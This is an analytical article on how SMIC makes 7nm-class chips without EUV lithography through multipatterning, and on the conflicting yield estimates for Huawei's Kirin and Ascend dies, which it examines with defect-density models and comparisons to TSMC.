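# SMIC's 7nm yields without EUV lithography and what they do to chip costs

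## How SMIC makes 7nm chips without EUV, and how yield is calculated

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, which means it makes chips that other firms design. Its best-known customer for advanced chips is Huawei, whose HiSilicon arm designs Kirin processors for phones and Ascend processors for AI. Huawei bought its best chips from TSMC in Taiwan until export controls ended that supply in late 2020. In 2023 it launched the Mate 60 Pro phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and measures them, found that SMIC had made the processor on a second-generation 7nm-class process called N+2. TechInsights reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that the later Kirin 9030 uses a third generation, N+3. The term "7nm" is the name of a process generation and no longer refers to the size of any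 feature on the chip.

SMIC runs both processes without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints fine patterns with 13.5 nm light and which export controls keep out of China. It uses immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography instead, which shines 193 nm light through a film of water. TSMC and Intel both made 7nm products this way, as James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, though with longer cycle times and "probably lower" yields. Die yield is the share of dies (the rectangular pieces cut from a wafer) that work well enough to sell. SMIC publishes no yields for these processes, and outside figures for Ascend dies disagree, ranging from about 20% to 40% or more.

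### Why one exposure is not enough

A lithography scanner projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the leading scanners, gives the smallest printable feature as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect, and k1 is a process factor that physics keeps at 0.25 or above. Immersion scanners have an NA of 1.35, so the floor is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Chipmakers usually talk about pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. With lines and gaps of equal width the pitch is twice the feature size, which puts the theoretical limit near 71 nm.

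Real machines stop a little short of that. The specifications for ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, an immersion scanner, list a resolution of 38 nm, which means a pitch of 76 nm. Chip designers add some margin to that. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm on the N+3 wiring layers at the limit of single exposure. Finer pitches need multipatterning, which means several exposures for one layer, or one exposure plus extra deposition and etching.

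The older method splits the pattern between two masks. The chipmaker exposes every other line and etches those lines into a hard layer on the wafer, then strips the resist, applies a fresh coat, exposes the missing lines from a second mask and etches again. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Two patterns with an 80 nm pitch interleave into one with a 40 nm pitch. Siemens' *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One* (2015) describes neighbouring shapes from the two masks as prone to misalignment, because a factory can align each step only so precisely.

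Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this by using a thin film to double the number of lines. One exposure prints sacrificial lines, called cores or mandrels, at twice the final pitch. The chipmaker coats them with the film and etches straight down, so that the film survives only on their side walls. Dissolving the cores leaves two thin walls, or spacers, for every line the scanner printed. Because both spacers come from the same line, the chipmaker doesn't have to align a second mask to print the other half of a dense pattern. A second mask is still needed to cover areas or cut lines, because spacers form long continuous lines and a circuit needs short ones.

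Doing this twice is called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, a paper from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes a flow that starts with core lines printed in a single immersion exposure. Engineers deposit the first spacer film, etch it and remove the cores. They then repeat these steps, using the remaining spacers as the new cores. The final lines are four times as dense as the printed ones, with a pitch of 32 nm in imec's case. Since a single exposure can reach a pitch of 76 nm, one round of spacers can reach 38 nm and two rounds 19 nm.

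The "one exposure" in that account covers only the bare grid of lines. To break the grid into wires at 32 nm pitch with immersion light alone, imec estimated that three more masks, called block masks, would be needed, each with its own exposure and etch. That makes four exposures where EUV could in principle use one. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, gives a higher count of up to five masks for an SAQP layer, one for the cores and four for cuts and blocks. The article discusses a patent application for a 24 nm pitch, which SMIC first filed in China in October 2024. SMIC proposes reusing the cut and block masks to pattern looser LELE areas elsewhere on the same layer, which would add design freedom without adding masks.

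### What SMIC uses on N+2 and N+3

A chip of this class has fins at the bottom, which are upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. Gates run across the fins, and above them is metal wiring in numbered layers, with M0 the lowest. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 directly and gave most of the changes from N+2 as percentages, so the N+2 pitches can be calculated from those figures. Their comparison chip is a MediaTek phone processor made on N6, a TSMC 7nm-class process that uses some EUV.

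| Layer | N+2 pitch (nm) | N+3 pitch (nm) | TSMC N6 pitch (nm) | Patterning on N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | – | about 32 | 34 | SAQP |
| Gates | 63 | 57 | 57 | double, judging by pitch |
| M0 | 40 | 32.5 | 40 | SAQP |
| M1 | 42 | 38 | 57 | SADP |
| M2 | 42 | 40 | 40 | SADP |
| M3 | 44 | 44 | 40 | double, judging by pitch |
| M4 to M6 | – | 80–82 | – | single exposure |

No metal layer on N+2 has a pitch below about 40 nm, so double patterning is enough for all of them. On N+3, the M0 pitch drops to 32.5 nm, below the 38 nm that one round of spacers can reach, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for that layer. The M1 pitch is right at the limit. TSMC's original N7 process, which used no EUV, is generally listed with a 33 nm fin pitch. Quadruple patterning of fins was therefore part of 7nm manufacturing from the start, and N+2 very likely uses it too.

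Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on SMIC's N+3, slightly more than the 107.7 million of N6. Part of that comes from tighter pitches, and the rest from layout techniques such as placing the gate's contact directly above the transistor.

### Counting the exposures

The most commonly cited count of lithography steps for 7nm without EUV comes from *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* (van den Brink, 2014), a set of slides by ASML's then president and technology chief. Van den Brink projected that 7nm would take 34 lithography steps if made entirely with immersion, against 9 with EUV. Without EUV, the number of overlay measurements, which check how well one patterned layer lines up with another, would rise from 12 to between 59 and 65. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the step count as "up to 34 patterning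 steps".

The 34 masks labelled on the slide cover seven critical layers, with nine masks on the busiest. Some accounts wrongly treat 34 as the count for one layer, and others as the count for the whole chip. The same slide shows only six steps for a 28nm chip, far too few for a complete process, so its counts don't cover whole chips. The per-layer error may come from confusing the figure with another of van den Brink's remarks from 2014, reported in eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, that some layers would need as many as 13 passes through an immersion scanner.

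The figure of 34 also calls for caution because it was a forecast from a company that sells EUV machines, and it described a finer chip than the 7nm chips that were eventually made. The roadmap in the same slides gives 7nm logic a metal half-pitch of 16 nm, or a pitch of 32 nm, compared with 40 nm for N+2. The forecast probably overstates the burden on N+2 and is closer to that on N+3, although N+3 is that tight only at M0 and in the fins.

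*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), also written for SemiAnalysis, gives the best public estimate for the whole process, a little over 60 lithography layers for SMIC's 7nm, of which about 40 are critical. If EUV replaced 34 of 60 exposures with 9, the total would fall to 35, so the process without EUV would take about 1.7 times as many. This is consistent with *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, which says multipatterning takes up to twice as many exposures in total. TechInsights has a firmer number, from the complete N+3 mask set it reconstructed for its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which it sells to subscribers.

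### What the exposures do to output

Every exposure occupies a scanner, so a factory with a fixed number of scanners trades exposures per wafer against wafers per month. Patel and colleagues worked this out for SMIC's first 7nm factory, which they heard would have 15 advanced immersion scanners. ASML advertises 330 wafer passes an hour for its fastest model in that family. Patel and colleagues halved this to 165, on the assumption that SMIC uses older versions and twice the light dose. The sum is then

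15 scanners × 165 passes × 24 hours × 30 days ÷ 60 exposures ≈ 29,700 wafers a month,

which they round to 30,000. The calculation has the scanners running every hour of the month. The table below repeats it for other exposure counts and adds a column in which the machines run 80% of the time, an assumed figure.

| Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month, no downtime | Wafers a month, 80% running time |
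|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35,600 | 28,500 |
| 60 | 29,700 | 23,800 |
| 70 | 25,500 | 20,400 |
| 80 | 22,300 | 17,800 |

Going from 60 exposures per wafer to 80 cuts output by a quarter. The estimate is too high because it leaves out downtime, but also too low because about 20 of the 60 layers are not critical and could go through older machines. With only 40 exposures on the advanced scanners and 80% running time, the estimate is back up at 35,600, so 30,000 is a reasonable figure for 15 scanners. Patel and colleagues also report a rumour of 50,000, which would require 50 exposures per wafer and about 230 passes an hour.

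However, scanner time understates the work SAQP involves. Moving M0 from double to quadruple patterning still takes one core exposure and adds perhaps one to three cut or block masks, which would lower output by 5% at most. Most of the extra work is deposition and etching, which are done on other machines. These steps lengthen the time each wafer takes and reduce the number of working dies.

### How each step costs yield

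ASML specifies the NXT:1980Fi's machine-matched overlay at 2.5 nm. If LELE produces 20 nm lines with 20 nm gaps, a shift of that size turns two equal gaps into one of 17.5 nm and one of 22.5 nm. The chip may still work, but there is less room for further error. imec published an error budget for blocks placed on SAQP lines at 32 nm pitch. The end of a block could stray 8 nm either way before it failed to cut its own trench or pinched the neighbouring one, and overlay and random variation in the resist together took up about 6 nm of that. imec was placing one EUV block mask, whereas an immersion-only factory has to align three. For litho-etch methods, Ai, Su and colleagues in Beijing (2026) modelled a quadruple-patterning flow to find out how much each source of error contributes to misplaced edges.

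Self-alignment removes much of the overlay problem but makes line width matter more. In SADP the spacers stand on the edges of the core, so one gap is as wide as the core and the next is whatever space remains. If cores are 20 nm wide at an 80 nm pitch, with spacers 20 nm thick, the gaps are 20 nm where the core stood and 80 − 20 − 2 × 20 = 20 nm between the spacers of neighbouring cores. If the cores print 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 nm and 18 nm across the wafer. Engineers call this pitch walking, and in SAQP errors from the first round of spacers carry over to the second. Ahmad and Wagner found M0 wires on N+3 alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which they attribute to quadruple patterning. They also found that the M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those of M1 and M2. These measurements are evidence of tight tolerances, but they come from a handful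 of cross-sections of chips that SMIC had already sold, so they are little help in estimating how many dies fail.

Each deposition, etch and clean can also leave particles or residue on the wafer. For metal at 32 nm pitch, close to that of SMIC's M0, imec (2018) estimated that combining SAQP with EUV block masks would take roughly 60% fewer process steps than an all-immersion flow, and that a single EUV exposure would take roughly 80% fewer. The shorter flow could save days or weeks on each batch of wafers, giving engineers more chances each year to run a batch, find what went wrong and improve the yield. EUV also causes random defects, because so few photons reach the resist that some contacts fail to print and some neighbouring lines touch. Fewer steps should still reduce failures, but not necessarily in proportion.

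TechInsights expects N+3's tight metal pitch to cause "significant yield challenges", in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. TechInsights based this engineering judgement on the pitches and had no production data from SMIC.

Small losses at each manufacturing step compound. In a hypothetical process with 40 critical steps, each of which ruins 0.5% of the dies that reach it, about 82% of the dies survive (0.995^40). With a loss of 1% per step, 67% would survive, and with 0.1%, 96% would. SMIC's step count alone is therefore not enough to calculate its yield.

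### The yield formula

A loss per step depends on the size of the die as well as on the step, because a bigger die is a bigger target. Engineers therefore work with defect density, D, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of finished wafer. If defects fall at random and independently, a die of area A catches A × D of them on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it catches none:

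Y = exp(−A × D)

This formula gives the same yield for the 40-step example. For a die of 1 square centimetre, about the size of the Kirin 9000S (107 square millimetres), a 0.5% loss per step means that each step adds about 0.005 defects per square centimetre. Forty steps make D = 0.2, so the yield is exp(−0.2), or 82%. At the same defect density, this hypothetical process would yield only exp(−1.2), or 30%, for a die of 6 square centimetres, the scale of a large AI processor.

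Extra patterning steps also hurt large dies more. Add ten steps of the same quality, so that D rises to 0.25. The small die goes from 82% to 78%, losing one good die in twenty. The large one goes from 30% to 22% and loses about a quarter of its good dies. Layout can make this worse. Spacer methods suit straight parallel lines, and van den Brink put the penalty for designing a 10nm chip that way at 15% more die area, which goes straight into the exponent. (N+3's density suggests that SMIC and Huawei have won much of this back.)

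Real defects tend to cluster, so several often hit a die that one would have killed anyway. The negative binomial and Bose-Einstein models account for this unevenness in different ways, and usually give large dies a somewhat higher yield than the Poisson model does. With a typical, moderate clustering parameter of 2, the negative binomial model raises the 30% yield calculated above to 39%, while the small die's yield rises by less than a percentage point.

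All of these models count dies killed by defects. Patel and colleagues separate those losses from parametric yield, the share of otherwise working dies that also meet their speed and power limits. Overlay and line-width errors often lower parametric yield by making a transistor slow or leaky without breaking it. The chipmaker can raise parametric yield by relaxing the limits and selling more variable chips. Die yield is the defect-limited yield multiplied by the parametric yield, so it is hard to infer the defect density, D, from a reported die yield alone. A yield of 30% on a 6 square centimetre die implies a D of 0.2 if every working die meets its specification, but about 0.12 if only 60% do.

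## The case that SMIC's yields are too low to be economic

SMIC has to process every die on a wafer but can sell only the good ones, so a good die costs more as yield falls. The usual example is Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip built around one large processor die. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. A source told CSIS that only about 16 of them worked fully, so SMIC has to recover the cost of five dies from each good one. Benzinga's *Huawei renforce la production de puces AI malgré l'interdiction de Taiwan Semi* gives an estimated yield of 60% for Nvidia's H100 AI chip at TSMC, which would have to recover the cost of fewer than two dies from each good one.

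In February 2024 the Financial Times (in an article reposted by Today in the Markets as *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*) reported that SMIC was charging well above TSMC's prices while its yield was "less than one-third of TSMC's". In the same article Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered whether Huawei and SMIC just wanted to show the government that it could be done, and said, "If money is no object, then it might happen." Commentators in Asia Times that week called SMIC's plan for 5nm chips more of a political project than a commercial one.

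Low yields also delayed deliveries. Potkin reported for Reuters in November 2024 (*Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*) that they had forced Huawei to cut its production targets for the 910B. ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 of the chips that year and received fewer than 30,000 by July. An earlier Reuters report, summarised by TechPowerUp, described Huawei prioritising Ascend chips over its Kirin phone processors, even though the smaller phone dies yield better. The priority seems to have changed by September 2025, when *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reported that SMIC gave Ascend a relatively low share of its capacity because phone processors "just make better business sense".

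The same doubts apply to the newer N+3 process. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) says SMIC can make phone processors on N+3 but predicts low yields on much larger AI dies. It suggests China might carry on out of "national pride" even without commercial success. *American Affairs* describes pressure on SMIC to push its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs.

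The break-even yield depends on the selling price, and Huawei's customers can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Potkin wrote that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable, but gave no source. This can't be right as a general rule, because TSMC's estimated 60% yield on the H100 would fall short. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time, with a yield of nearly 40%. Huawei was aiming for 60%. If the report is right, Huawei needed far less than 70% to stop losing money on Ascend chips, though it had kept making them at a loss until then, which fits the political explanation.

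### Where the figures come from

Without yields from SMIC itself, the case rests on nine figures from journalists, CSIS and investment banks. ChosunBiz, a South Korean business daily, published one of them in June 2024, and TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024) relayed it in English. Saleem's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units Of Its Ascend 910 Series* quotes an estimate by the bank Mizuho. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports the bank's forecast, which became public through a snippet on social media. Kim's *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (2026) takes Goldman Sachs's figure from the South China Morning Post.

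| Date | Origin | Product | Yield as reported | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Financial Times | not given | "less than one-third of TSMC's" | no source given |
| Jun 2024 | ChosunBiz, via TrendForce | 910B | "around 20%" | press report |
| Nov 2024 | Reuters (Potkin) | 910C | "around 20%" | one person briefed on the results |
| Nov 2024 | Reuters (Potkin) | 910B | "only around 50%" | unnamed sources |
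| Feb 2025 | Financial Times | "latest AI chips" | "close to 40 per cent" | two unnamed people |
| Mar 2025 | CSIS | 910B | "roughly 20 percent" | unnamed source |
| May 2025 | Mizuho, via Saleem | 910A, 910B and 910C | "~30%" | analyst's estimate |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | 910B | 30% in 2025, 70% by 2027 | analysts' forecast |
| Aug 2026 | Goldman Sachs, via Kim | all advanced chips | 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030, 75% in 2035 | forecasting model |

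The February 2024 figure, a third of TSMC's yield, is the vaguest. Three people close to Chinese chip companies gave the Financial Times its price comparison, but the newspaper cited no source for its sentence on yield, which doesn't mention a chip or a process. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* and Asia Times both repeated it as a figure for 7nm. A third of TSMC's yield could mean 30% on a small phone die or 20% on a large AI die. Engineers quoted by Asia Times thought SMIC might manage 50% at 7nm, but a third of even a perfect yield is only 33%. *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024), on the trade site Telecoms.com, suggested that the newspaper's sources had an interest in how Chinese chipmaking was portrayed.

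Repetition has made some of the figures look better supported than they are. Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite* credited ChosunBiz's 20% to TrendForce, so readers can easily mistake one Korean report for two independent findings. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, September 2026) gave the 910C's yield as 20–40% without naming a source. The two ends of that range are the Reuters figure from 2024 and the Financial Times figure from 2025, presented as current.

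The Financial Times's 40% has a similar problem. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA H100* quotes the newspaper as saying that the yield had doubled from 20% "about a year ago". Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, took this to mean that the 910C's yield had doubled since the Reuters report, which they misdated to September 2024. But according to the same Financial Times article, Huawei wasn't producing the 910C at all a year before February 2025. The earlier 20% was probably the 910B's, in which case the doubling compares two different products. Reuters' 20% for the 910C must come from trial production, since Huawei was only sending out samples at the time.

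CSIS's sources rejected the 40% figure outright and said the true yield was still 20%. CSIS attributed the low yield partly to a shortage of inspection and measurement tools, and expected it to rise as SMIC installed more equipment and ran more wafers.

The banks estimated yields and published no measurements. Mizuho's estimate takes up half a sentence in a note about Nvidia and covers the whole 910 series, including the original chip, which TSMC made. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) presented it as a figure for the 910C. Morgan Stanley used its 30% yield estimate to forecast revenue from Chinese AI chips, and cut its 2025 forecast from 146 billion yuan to 58.5 billion. (Zafar printed these figures as millions, but 58.5 million yuan would cover little more than a thousand chips at the bank's price of 50,000 yuan each.) *Morgan Stanley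 upgrades SMIC on rising demand for China-made AI chips* reports that the bank later raised its 2027 forecast from 136 billion yuan to 180 billion, partly because Chinese toolmakers had replaced imported equipment that had been holding production back.

Goldman Sachs's 23% is the only new figure from 2026, and it is hard to reconcile with the others. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* describes it as SMIC's yield across its advanced processes, which would include phone chips. CSIS put SMIC's phone-chip yield at 50–70%. If phone chips yield 50% and AI dies 20%, the average is 23% only if nine wafers in ten carry AI dies. Ascend's share of SMIC's wafers in 2025 was much smaller than that. Either Goldman was mainly describing large AI dies, or it expects N+3 to yield considerably less than N+2. In the same model, SMIC adds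 capacity for 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month every year through 2031. Caixin's *China's Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) attributes the faster investment to demand for AI. Expansion on that scale goes well beyond a demonstration for the government, even if the state is paying for part of it.

### Good dies and partly good dies

Tom's Hardware doubted the ChosunBiz figure as soon as it appeared. Its article *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* found that some programs translated the Korean as saying that four out of five chips were defective, and others as saying that four out of five had defects. Chipmakers routinely salvage large dies by switching off the faulty cores, so a chip with defects may still be fit for sale. Tom's Hardware guessed that 20% of the dies were perfect and that Huawei could sell many of the rest as slower versions.

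It also argued that the total yield couldn't be as low as 20% because production would then make no financial sense. But that assumes SMIC wouldn't make chips at a loss, which is the point in dispute. The argument that defective dies can be salvaged is better. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts at least four models of the 910B and notes that they have fewer active AI cores than the original 910. A die with one dead core can still meet the specification of a model that requires fewer cores than the die contains. Even a count of "fully functional" dies may therefore include some with defects.

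CSIS's source said that about 20% of dies were fully functional and an unknown share worked with reduced performance. CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have added the two groups together to reach 40%. On a wafer of 80 dies, that would mean 16 fully functional dies and another 16 slower ones. The slower dies would help SMIC's economics only if someone bought them, and CSIS reports that Huawei's customers show little interest. This might also explain Reuters' 50% figure for the 910B, although Reuters defined yield as the share of chips that are fully functional.

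### Dies and packages

The 910C joins two 910B dies and their high-bandwidth memory in a single package. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. A "910C yield" could therefore mean the share of good dies, the share of good packages, or the two multiplied together.

The differences are large. Suppose 40 of every 100 dies pass their tests and are packaged in pairs. If 15 of the 20 packages survive, only 30 of the original 100 dies end up in a working product. If Reuters' 20% also combines die and packaging losses, the same packaging survival rate implies a die yield of about 27%.

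Reuters' figure for the 910C is also close to what its figure for the 910B would imply if Huawei paired dies without testing them, which may be a coincidence. If half of all 910B dies are good, both dies would be good in 25% of packages, and about 19% of the 910Cs would work after packaging losses. Chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them to avoid this waste, so Huawei probably doesn't build the chip that way. But someone estimating the 910C's yield on paper could easily have made this calculation. Morgan Stanley does something similar when it counts a wafer as either 78 dies for the 910B or 39 for the 910C.

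### Which factory, and which process

TSMC, not SMIC, made some of these Ascend dies, which Huawei ordered through shell companies despite the export controls. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them, and Patel and Kourabi's team put the total above 2.9 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reported that TechInsights had found a TSMC die in a 910B, and the research group Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies in the 910C.

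A stock of that size could have supplied the entire product line for a time. The Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, which would take 500,000 dies before packaging losses, or about a sixth of the larger estimate. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in both chips, because Huawei's roadmap shows a next generation less powerful than the 910C. Patel and colleagues disagree, and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs. Either way, a 910C yield from that period may partly reflect TSMC's dies or Huawei's packaging. Similarly, if Huawei was drawing on its stock of TSMC dies, the Ascend line could have made the profit reported in February 2025 while SMIC's own dies still lost money.

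Sources also disagree about which SMIC process the 910B uses. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives N+1, SMIC's first 7nm-class process, and takes the large die as a sign that N+1 packs transistors less densely than TSMC's N7+. Tom's Hardware's later report on yields gives N+2. According to Asia Business Daily's *Major Chinese Players like Baidu Flock to Domestic Chips*, TrendForce thought N+2 or something finer was likely, but Tom's Hardware's *Evidence mounts that China has sanctions-defying 5nm tech* took TrendForce to be describing the 910B's successor. N+2 is more likely for the dies SMIC was making by late 2024, because Reuters placed the 910C on N+2 and the 910C reportedly uses the same die as the 910B. If early 910Bs did use N+1, ChosunBiz's 20% yield would describe an older process, and part of any later improvement would come from the change of process.

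In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of its stockpiled dies in 2026. Huawei's new chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller dies to improve yield.

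## The case that the process is sound and large dies explain the low figures

A process can work well on phone chips and still yield only 20% on the Ascend 910B. The 910B's processor die measures 666 square millimetres, nearly five times the area of the Kirin 9020 phone processor (137 square millimetres), so it has nearly five times as many defects on average. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 20% on the Ascend die yields about 72% on the Kirin. On this view, the low figures are mainly due to the size of Huawei's AI dies, and SMIC's process is reasonably sound for its age.

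SemiAnalysis made this case in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023), within weeks of the Mate 60 Pro's launch and before anyone had published a yield for the 910B. The firm was responding to commentators who put SMIC's yield at 10%. Its sources in China put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice the firm's figure for TSMC's N6 and N5 (5nm) processes.

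### What SemiAnalysis had to go on

Patel called the 0.14 figure "hearsay" that month in the ChinaTalk interview *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. Nobody has attached a name, a product or a counting method to it. The product matters because chipmakers don't always quote one defect density for a whole process. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*, TSMC began reporting defect density for phone chips separately from dies of 250 square millimetres and above. The N+2 chip under discussion in September 2023 was a phone processor, so 0.14 probably describes phone chips.

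Patel and colleagues also looked at TechInsights' cross-sections of the Kirin 9000S. The transistors, contacts and lower wiring looked clean, whereas a low-yielding process tends to produce wavy lines. Waviness raises resistance and slows transistors, so straight lines are a mild sign of good parametric yield, but they are a poor guide to defect density. Even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, there would be only one killer defect per two square centimetres on average. That area is larger than the chip, and a cross-section image is typically less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The chip TechInsights examined had also already passed its tests.

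Benchmarks on Chinese forums showed little difference in performance between Mate 60 Pros. By contrast, when Samsung had trouble making Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, phones with that chip differed by as much as 10%, which typically happens when a manufacturer loosens the limits chips must meet to raise parametric yield. But nobody had tested many Mate 60 Pros under the same conditions, and Huawei could also have kept the phones uniform by setting strict limits and discarding many slow chips.

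The Kirin 9000S and the Samsung-made Snapdragon both include a small Arm core, the A510. SMIC's version performed about as well as Samsung's and used about the same power, although Samsung's process was nominally a generation ahead. Patel and colleagues attribute this partly to good yield at SMIC and poor yield at Samsung. The comparison is stronger evidence that SMIC's working transistors perform well than that most of its dies work.

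They conceded that "None of this is bullet proof". They were on firmer ground in rejecting the 10% figure. A 10% yield on the Kirin 9000S, at 107 square millimetres, would mean a defect density of about 2.2, and at that level fewer than one Ascend die in a million would work. SMIC could not have made the 910B at all. (The 10% could survive only if most of the losses were parametric.)

Two years later, in September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis instead called yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes "poor". They blamed immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. The first two are problems with the process or its circumstances, so SemiAnalysis no longer holds that large dies alone explain the low yields. It still expected yields to improve, and described those in its production forecast as conservative.

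The change is less of a reversal than it looks. In 2023 Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would need about two years before it could make large AI dies, but according to TrendForce's summary of a June 2024 ChosunBiz report, the 910B had already been in mass production for more than half a year. If SMIC started making 666 square millimetre dies within months of the first phone to use its N+2 process, a low yield is roughly what one would expect.

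### TSMC made 7nm chips without EUV

The best argument that immersion lithography can yield well at 7nm is that TSMC has done it. TSMC ramped its N7 process to more than 100,000 wafers a month on ASML's NXT:1980i, the original version of the scanner SMIC uses. Volume production began in April 2018, according to TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020), and by July 2020 TSMC had made a billion good dies.

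TSMC also published a defect density, which Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reports as 0.09 per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began. A die the size of the 910B's would have yielded about 55% at that density. TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit, proven process maturity* calls N7's reduction in defects the fastest in the company's history up to then.

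N7+ is a more direct test of what EUV adds, because it replaced a few of N7's critical immersion layers with EUV. TSMC (2019) announced that N7+ yields were similar to N7's, which suggests that multipatterning had reduced N7's final yield only a little. But N7+ reached that level within months, while N7 had been in production for more than a year, so EUV may affect the speed of improvement more than the final yield. Cutress put N5's defect density at 0.10 to 0.11 in August 2020, lower than N7's at the same stage, and thought this might be because one EUV step replaced about four immersion steps. A chart that TSMC showed in 2025, described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, also has defects falling more gradually on N7 and N6 than on N5. TSMC had more experience by then, however, so EUV can't explain the whole difference.

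None of this proves that SMIC can do the same. Intel had unrestricted access to equipment and used the same family of scanners for its own 7nm-class process, first called 10nm, but the process ran years late. Doug O'Laughlin, an industry analyst who appeared with Patel on ChinaTalk, took this as a compliment to SMIC, which had shipped in less time and with more restrictions. But two of the world's best-equipped chipmakers tried immersion-only 7nm, and one of them struggled badly.

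TSMC had support from toolmakers that SMIC lacks. Toolmakers' engineers keep machines running, supply spares and upgrades, and work with the customer on new processes. ChosunBiz's sources said that SMIC's machines broke down often, that it had too few maintenance engineers, that suppliers were reluctant to visit, and that its 7nm line ran on machines and parts bought before the sanctions. Because of the shortage of inspection tools that CSIS reported, engineers also find some defects late or not at all. In 2023 Patel and colleagues listed servicing and measurement equipment among the things Washington would have to restrict to stop SMIC. Their optimism assumed SMIC would keep its access to both.

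Production volume also affects yield. TSMC attributes falling defect densities to the number of wafers it runs and the variety of products on them, and its N7 process had more than 100 products from dozens of customers. SMIC runs far fewer wafers and makes far fewer products. Ahmad and Wagner found only one library of standard cells, the building blocks of a chip's layout, in the Kirin 9030, while TSMC's N6 offers two. They linked this partly to SMIC's smaller customer base.

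TSMC's N7 is also a closer precedent for N+2 than for N+3. N7's tightest metal pitch was 40 nm, and N+2's is about the same or slightly looser. N+3's is 32.5 nm, which TSMC never attempted on N7.

### From defect density to yield and back

The formula Y = exp(−A × D) converts a defect density D into a yield Y for a die of any area A. The table applies it to the Kirin 9020, the 910B's die and one of the two main dies in the newer Ascend 950. It counts only losses from random defects.

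| Defects per cm² | Where the figure comes from | Kirin 9020, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910B die, 666 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | TSMC's N5 and N6, from Patel and colleagues | 91% | 76% | 63% |
| 0.09 | TSMC's N7 after three quarters | 88% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.14 | SMIC in 2023, from Patel and colleagues | 83% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.18 | implied by a 30% yield on the 910B | 78% | 49% | 30% |
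| 0.24 | implied by a 20% yield on the 910B | 72% | 38% | 20% |

The defect density implied by a reported yield is D = −ln(Y) / A, where Y is the yield and A is the die area. For the 910B's die, a 20% yield gives 1.61 / 6.66, or 0.24 defects per square centimetre. A 40% yield gives 0.14, the same as SemiAnalysis's figure from 2023.

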